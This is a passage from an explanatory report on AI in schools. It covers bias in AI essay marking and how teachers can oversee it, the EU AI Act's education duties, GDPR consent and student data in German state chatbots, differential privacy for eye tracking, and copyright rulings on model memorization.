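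Educator training, another of the six remedies, has reached many teachers but may not have prepared them for this task. About half had training in digital technology during the last school year, on topics from learning apps to AI, averaging 24 hours according to the slides in Bitkom's *Wie stehen Lehrkräfte zur Digitalisierung der Schulen?* (2026). Bitkom's *Lehrkräfte geben sich gute Noten* (2026) reports that 64 percent rate their own digital skills as good or very good, while only about a quarter want further training in AI. Skill with tools such as digital whiteboards does little to help teachers notice that a model is harsher on some pupils.

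Experiments support human oversight more than the survey does. In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring*, Xiao and colleagues had novices and experts grade essays with a model's help. The graders became faster and more accurate, especially on essays where the model was less confident in its score. Flagging such essays shows teachers which scores to check, although a model can also be confident in a biased score.

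In three experiments in the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared how people respond to advice from an algorithm and from a human expert (*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, 2023). People were no more likely to follow the algorithm's advice, which counts against a general tendency to defer to machines. In one experiment, however, participants were more likely to follow advice from either source when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group. The effect did not appear among civil servants, who took part shortly after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm. A prejudiced reviewer may therefore correct a model's random mistakes but accept its biased ones, though awareness of the problem seems to help.

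Teachers have such prejudices, and any judgment of the models has to take that into account. In *(Biased) Grading of Students' Performance*, Bonefeld and Dickhäuser (2018) asked about 200 trainee teachers in Germany to mark a dictation supposedly written by "Max" or "Murat". The trainees counted about the same number of errors for both but gave Murat the worse grade. In *Experimental Evidence on Teachers' Racial Bias in Student Evaluation* (2020), David Quinn had 1,549 American teachers rate a piece of writing. On a vague scale, they rated it lower when the author seemed to be Black, but the difference disappeared when they used a rubric that spelled out the criteria.

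A biased model may still be fairer than the teacher it assists. A school should compare the teacher alone, the teacher with a clear rubric, and the teacher with a model, but none of the grading studies discussed here makes this comparison. Testers can measure a model's bias more precisely than a teacher's, because they can give the model the same essay a thousand times. But a model's bias can also affect far more pupils. A pupil whom one teacher marks unfairly will have other teachers, while a model used across a whole state would make the same mistake with every pupil of that kind, every year.

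Ordinary review is poorly suited to catching this, because a half-point deduction looks reasonable on any single essay. It would be better for teachers to mark a random sample without seeing the model's scores. Seßler and colleagues estimate that a typical teacher of German with three classes corrects around 600 essays a year. Marking one in ten blind would mean 60 essays, which would preserve most of the time saved. Ten teachers who pooled their samples would have enough essays to compare large groups of pupils, though small groups would still need an audit.

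### What the law requires, and when

European law assigns some of this work to particular people. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists uses for which a system counts as high-risk and carries extra legal duties. In education, these are deciding on admission, evaluating what students have learned, assessing what level of education a person should receive, and detecting cheating during tests. The list covers software that marks essays to measure learning, but probably not a chatbot that only explains fractions, so the rules would mostly not apply to the unequal explanations that the audits found.

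The Act makes several of the six remedies legal duties. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and must explain the system's limits to the schools that use it. They must also design it so that a person can interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The Act mentions the risk of automation bias. Schools must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and tell those affected that it helps to make decisions about them.

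The Act has gaps. It exempts some systems that only prepare a human assessment, provided they do not profile people, and a developer might argue that its system's marks are just a draft for the teacher. A general chatbot is not high-risk simply because a teacher could mark essays with it. If a school adopts one for marking, the school itself may take on the legal duties of a developer, which few schools could fulfil.

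The duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus had postponed them to December 2, 2027, almost five years after Kasneci and her co-authors published their preprint. Until then, the Act does not require schools to put a competent person in charge of their marking software.

*Europe's AI Imperative* (Kasneci, Gasser and colleagues, 2025), a plan to make Europe more competitive in AI, also addresses how strict such rules should be. Its eight authors are all at TUM, with Gjergji Kasneci listed first and Enkelejda Kasneci last. The paper recommends "light-touch" regulatory sandboxes for high-risk uses, where companies can test a system under supervision before it has to meet every market requirement. It also recommends that regulators revisit definitions and risk levels every 18 months in fast-moving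 areas such as generative AI.

The same plan calls for credibly enforced audits of high-risk systems, carried out by outside agencies. In education, this would be stricter than the AI Act, which generally lets developers of such systems assess their own compliance. Audits would also address bias better than oversight by individual teachers, because an auditor can compare groups across thousands of essays. Strict audits are compatible with the light touch if they take place before schools buy the product.

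The plan does not discuss AI in schools as a high-risk use. It gives health care, manufacturing and the creative industries as examples of fields that need their own rules, and it does not specify which requirements a sandbox would relax. This gap matters more in a school than in a factory because a company chooses to enter a sandbox, while pupils would have to attend class either way. A trial of marking software would therefore need to treat the teacher's mark as the one that counts and provide a quick way to correct the record when the two marks differ.

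## Student data and copyright: what consent and permission can protect

Pupils who have to attend class cannot easily refuse the software their teacher uses, and this weakens one of the main privacy remedies in the 2023 paper. Kasneci and colleagues propose six remedies against the theft and misuse of student data:

- clear policies that comply with laws such as the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation
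- openness toward families, with "obligatory consent before data collection and use"
- technical protection such as anonymization and encryption
- regular audits
- a plan for responding to incidents
- training for staff and students

### One essay's path

Suppose a 14-year-old writes an essay about the year her mother was ill. Her teacher uses a private account to paste it into a commercial chatbot and asks for comments. Three of the remedies should have taken effect before this point. A policy should have named the tools teachers may use, training should have taught this teacher the policy, and the school should have told the family where such essays go.

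The teacher can delete the girl's name, but the rest of the text may still identify her. The data protection commissioner of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia warns in LDI NRW's *31. Bericht*, the annual report for 2025, that individual phrasing, typical mistakes, family problems and health details can all reveal who wrote a prompt. Models are good at this kind of inference. *A Survey on Privacy Risks and Protection in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 inferred personal attributes from Reddit posts, and its first guess was right 84 percent of the time.

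Encryption protects the essay on its way to the company and keeps a thief from reading it on a stolen disk. It does not normally hide the text from the company, because the model has to process readable words to comment on them. The family therefore depends on the contract to limit what the company does with the essay. If the terms allow training on users' text, the company may use the essay for a purpose unrelated to the girl's education. Addae, Rogachova and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* that deleting it afterwards is hard, because a model spreads what it learns across its parameters and keeps no separate record to erase.

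Schools need an incident plan for data breaches, since the GDPR generally gives an organization 72 hours after discovering a breach to notify the authorities. But if the company writes only to the teacher's private address, the school may never find out. Audits are also limited, because a school can inspect its own practice but not a company's servers. Even a regulator can struggle to establish the facts. LDI NRW took part in talks with Apple about backing up school iPads, and Apple stated that it does not process the data for its own purposes. The contract was still unclear about this, so LDI NRW advises schools to avoid iCloud for now.

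Germany's data protection authorities consider it a structural flaw that the GDPR places most duties on whoever uses a product, although the manufacturer decides how it handles data. In December 2025 they called for a reform to make manufacturers responsible too. The 2023 paper does not specify who should carry out its privacy remedies, and a school could implement only some of them alone.

### Why consent is weak in a classroom

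Under the GDPR, consent is valid only if people give it freely, know what they are agreeing to and can withdraw it at any time. According to the regulation's introductory notes, consent is unlikely to be free where there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly when a public authority asks for it. A state school is a public authority and also grades its pupils, so their consent may not be free.

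The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepts that schools can sometimes rely on consent. Its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent* give the example of a school that wants to print pupils' photographs in a student magazine. Consent is valid there because pupils can refuse without losing any part of their education. But if the whole class uses a chatbot for feedback, a pupil who refuses gets less help than classmates unless the teacher offers an equally good alternative.

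Parental consent does not solve this, because a parent can be under as much pressure to agree as the child. Addae and colleagues point to Article 8 of the GDPR, which requires parental authorization for children under 16, though a country may lower that age to as low as 13. The article determines who may agree, and it applies only where an online service offered directly to a child relies on consent.

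The GDPR also lets public bodies such as schools process personal data when a task in the public interest requires it, provided that national or state law sets out the task. Public authorities cannot rely on "legitimate interests", as companies often do, when carrying out their tasks. LDI NRW regards two sections of the state's school law as a possible basis for using language models "for now". It adds that the risk assessment required before such a system is put into use may show that some uses need their own law.

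Berlin plans to add a new section to its school law, expected from August 2026. *KI Chatbot AIS.chat*, a presentation by the state's education ministry (Senatsverwaltung für Bildung, Jugend und Familie), lists the section's conditions: the service must help to fulfil a legal task and reduce risks, personal data must stay within a closed system, and users' data must not change the model.

Under a law like this, families lose their veto but can still object for reasons specific to their situation. The state has to show that it needs the data, and protection no longer depends on parents understanding an AI company's terms. This seems better for a tool that a whole class must use. Two of the paper's remedies can conflict here, because a school that insists on consent for compulsory software may fail to comply with the GDPR. Consent is better suited to optional uses, such as a university's trial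 of a new learning tool.

### What German states do now

Germany's 16 states have commissioned a chatbot from FWU, their joint media institute. It was called telli until May 2026, when it became AIS.chat (FWU, *Neuer Name für den KI-Chatbot*, 2026). By August it was available in 12 states (FWU, *KI-Chatbot für öffentliche Schulen*, 2026). AIS.chat is an interface to other companies' models, including Meta's Llama 3.3, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and each state chooses which to offer. The models run on servers in the EU, and FWU states that nobody passes the data on to third parties or trains models with it.

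This project fixes much of what went wrong with the essay. The commissioner in North Rhine-Westphalia welcomed it because the technical and organizational work would often overwhelm individual schools, and because users have accounts under pseudonyms. Responsibility also moves to a higher authority. In Berlin, the education ministry is legally the system's deployer and FWU runs it on the ministry's behalf, according to a government answer published by the state parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin.

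FWU calls the service fully compliant with data protection law. However, the terms that teachers in Saxony-Anhalt have to accept, FWU's *Nutzungsbedingungen (AIS.chat)*, state that the servers store saved chats unencrypted and that FWU's administrators and the developers may make spot checks to enforce the rules. Teachers may not enter sensitive personal data, which would probably exclude the essay about the mother's illness. They also may not use the chatbot to assess pupils' work, which avoids the problem of biased marks if teachers obey the rule.

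So the state's tool still relies on the teacher's judgment about what to type, though software can help a little. Fobizz, a commercial AI platform for schools, shows a warning when an entry looks like personal data, according to slides published by Stiftung Datenschutz (2026), a German data protection foundation. It does not block the entry, and a pattern-based filter will detect a telephone number more reliably than a sentence about a hospital visit. According to the same slides, careless use of fobizz's marking aid could also amount to an automated decision about a pupil, which the GDPR restricts.

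Berlin still depends on American companies. Its presentation names Microsoft's Irish subsidiary among the firms that host the models, alongside the German companies IONOS and T-Systems. Hosting in the EU keeps the data in Europe, but American law can in some cases compel a US company to hand over data it controls abroad.

This dependence caused a dispute in North Rhine-Westphalia. In November 2025 the school ministry started AI training for teachers with Microsoft, although the state's data protection commissioner had cautioned schools about the company's products. She was not involved in the project, according to News4teachers' *Schulministerium bietet mit Microsoft KI-Schulung für Lehrer an* (2025). Bildung-wissen.eu's essay *KI und der Bildungsauftrag von Schulen* (2026) objects that the ministry's learning modules advertise Microsoft's chatbot. One is titled "Copilot as companion", and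 another presents the move from leafing through books to getting fast answers from Bing and Copilot as progress.

Kasneci and colleagues recommend both partnerships with private companies, to share costs, and training in data protection. In this case the two conflicted. A teacher who learns about AI with Copilot will probably keep using Copilot, whatever the school's policy recommends. News4teachers' *Schluss mit Kabelsalat?* (2026) reported in November that six states had since decided to buy a joint school platform to reduce their reliance on Microsoft and Google. Using it will remain voluntary.

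### Personalization and bias checks both need data

Kasneci and her co-authors ask schools to protect student data strictly. Later in the paper, they recommend personalizing a model's output "by using student data", such as learning style, prior knowledge and performance. They do not discuss how the two recommendations fit together. The GDPR's principle of data minimization, which allows an organization to collect only the data its purpose requires, partly answers this question. Learning style fails that test because Pashler and colleagues, in *Learning Styles: Concepts and Evidence* (2008), found no adequate evidence that matching lessons to a pupil's supposed style improves learning. Prior knowledge and performance are much easier to justify.

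There is also evidence that information about a student's performance makes a model fairer. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) asked six models to act as school counselors. They wrote 900 short descriptions of American students and presented each one 15 times, once about "a student" and 14 times with a label such as "low-income" or "Hispanic male". For each case, the models answered three questions, such as whether the student should aim for a good university or go straight to work, on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers measured bias as the difference between a labelled student's average score and the unlabelled student's.

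When the description contained little besides the label, the models relied on stereotypes. In advice about life after graduation, low-income students scored 0.59 points below the unlabelled student and affluent students scored 0.39 points above. Across all groups, the average difference was 0.19 points when descriptions were vague and 0.07 when they included concrete facts such as grades and attendance.

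Some results differed from the average. DeepSeek Reasoner did not become fairer when given the facts. On one question, whether a student's difficulties come from lack of effort or from outside circumstances, the facts reversed the bias. When the description was vague but positive, the models attributed immigrant students' difficulties more to lack of effort than they did the unlabelled student's, by 0.25 points. When it gave average grades and attendance, they attributed immigrant students' difficulties more to outside circumstances, by 0.30 points.

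Adamczyk and colleagues conclude that educational AI should collect rich, objective information about students. Fairness conflicts with privacy less than this suggests, because the useful information described the student's record, while the bias came from background labels, which a school can often leave out. A teacher who wants an exercise for "a pupil who confuses the dative and the accusative" can get it without disclosing who the pupil is or what her parents earn. Attendance and disciplinary records are more sensitive, and their use is easier to justify in counseling than in a program that explains fractions.

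Checking for bias is harder to reconcile with privacy. An audit with invented student profiles needs no real data, but a school authority that wants to know whether real pupils get equally good help has to know which groups they belong to, and pseudonymous chats do not show this. Ethnic origin, religion and disability are among the GDPR's special categories of data, which organizations may process only under narrow exceptions. Family income and first language generally are not, so a school authority could more easily check whether the quality of help differs by income or language.

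The original AI Act contains an exception that lets developers of high-risk systems process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, with safeguards for the people concerned. The exception doesn't cover most chatbots that only explain things. According to LDI NRW, the European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would extend it to all other AI systems and to the organizations that use them. Schools' own rules may be stricter. Berlin's presentation states that an AI application may not process specially protected data at all. Such a rule protects pupils from exposure but makes it harder to find out whether a chatbot works less well for disabled pupils.

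### Conversations combined with eye tracking

Kasneci's later work goes further into privacy than the 2023 paper did. *Embedding Large Language Models into Extended Reality* (Bozkir, Özdel and colleagues, 2024), which she co-authored, is about virtual and augmented reality, where headsets can record eye and head movements. She and her co-authors expect characters powered by language models to make such worlds more engaging, so people would stay longer and tell the characters more about themselves. They suggest that these conversations, combined with the sensor data, could lead to "novel privacy invasions".

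They offer this as a hypothesis and ask for studies to test it, but the findings it builds on are well documented. Bozkir and colleagues cite research in which eye movements differed between girls and boys in a virtual lesson, revealed how skilled a goalkeeper was, and reflected people's sexual preferences. People have much less control over where they look than over what they mention in a conversation.

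One protection that Kasneci's group has studied is differential privacy. It means adding random noise to a result so that nobody can tell from it whether any particular person's data was included or what that data was. Formally, take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data. A method M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S].

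The number ε sets the strength of the protection. One person's data can make any result at most about 11 percent more likely at ε = 0.1, and up to 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1.

The added noise makes results less accurate, especially for small groups. If a school publishes the average mark of 25 pupils on a scale from 1 to 6, one pupil can shift that average by at most 0.2 points. With ε = 1, the standard method adds noise that typically moves the average by about 0.28 points. For 1,000 pupils the noise is a negligible 0.007 points, but for three second-language writers it is about 2.4, which would hide the half-point penalty that a bias check is meant to detect.

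Eye movements raise a further problem because each measurement resembles the one before it, which lets an attacker remove some of the noise added for privacy. Bozkir, Kasneci and three colleagues addressed this in *Differential privacy for eye tracking with temporal correlations* (2021) by splitting the recordings into chunks and adding the noise to their frequency components. They reported strong privacy with no essential loss of accuracy in classification tasks such as recognizing what type of document a person was reading.

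SARAkids, the TUM reading assistant that tracks a child's gaze, is a harder case because it has to detect which word the child is stuck on, while a rough pattern is enough to tell a comic from a textbook. Noise strong enough to hide the child's gaze could also hide where the child is struggling. Differential privacy is better suited to the statistics that researchers publish about many children. For live help, it would be safer to analyze the gaze on the child's own device and delete the recording right after. If such an assistant also held conversations, the 2024 hypothesis would apply to it directly.

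### Copyright and memorized text

A language model that memorizes its training data can expose private information and reproduce copyrighted text. The risk grows each time a passage appears in the training data, because its exact wording becomes more probable. If each of the next 50 tokens has a probability of 99 percent, the model will reproduce all 50 about 60 percent of the time. At 90 percent each, it will do so about once in 200 attempts. Carlini and colleagues showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021) that GPT-2 could reproduce hundreds of passages word for word, including people's contact details.

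Kasneci and colleagues suggest four remedies. Developers should ask authors for permission to train on their work and explain the purpose, and should respect the license terms of open content. Generated text should carry detailed terms of use, inherited where necessary from its sources, and users should know about these rules. Setting terms for generated text is difficult because a model does not normally record which source a sentence came from. Asking permission is practical for a university that fine-tunes a model on a publisher's chemistry exercises, but much less so for a general model trained on text from millions of websites, whose authors are often impossible to trace.

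EU law does not always require permission. The 2019 copyright directive lets research organizations copy works they have lawful access to so that they can analyze them by computer (text and data mining). Anyone else may do the same unless the rights holder has objected, and for online content the objection must be machine-readable. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these objections. The law thus leaves it to authors to object in time, rather than requiring developers to ask first, as Kasneci and her co-authors want.

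Courts have begun to decide how far this exception reaches. In December 2025, the higher regional court in Hamburg rejected a photographer's claim against LAION, an association that had downloaded one of his pictures to build a dataset for AI training. A month earlier, the Munich regional court had decided the first major German case about memorization in a language model. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, including the children's song "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei". ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics in response to simple prompts.

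OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular texts and that users are responsible for what they generate. The Munich court rejected both arguments, holding that lyrics memorized in a model's parameters are copies, that the exception for text and data mining covers analysis but not lasting storage, and that OpenAI is liable for the output. The judgment was not final when the court announced it. A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled differently on the image generator Stable Diffusion, holding that a model that does not store the works is not an infringing copy. The two courts applied different laws to different evidence, but they also disagree about what a trained model contains.

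If the Munich view prevails, the paper's first remedy becomes a legal requirement for works that a model memorizes, because the developer would need a license even if the author never objected. Developers cannot know in advance exactly which works their models will memorize, though removing duplicates from the training data makes memorization less likely. Teachers are even less able to identify these works. FWU requires AIS.chat's users to check other people's rights before reusing its output, but a teacher has little chance of recognizing a worksheet paragraph copied from a textbook she has never seen.

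The paper discusses authors whose texts go into a model but does not mention that pupils are authors too. German copyright law has no minimum age and protects any text that shows enough individual creativity. A vocabulary list would not qualify, but the essay about the mother's illness probably would. The rights belong to the girl, so her teacher cannot license the essay to a company by accepting the company's terms of use. She also cannot realistically object in machine-readable form to the use of a text that exists only in her exercise book and her teacher's chat history. A contract that forbids the company to train on pupils' work protects her better and covers both her privacy and her copyright.
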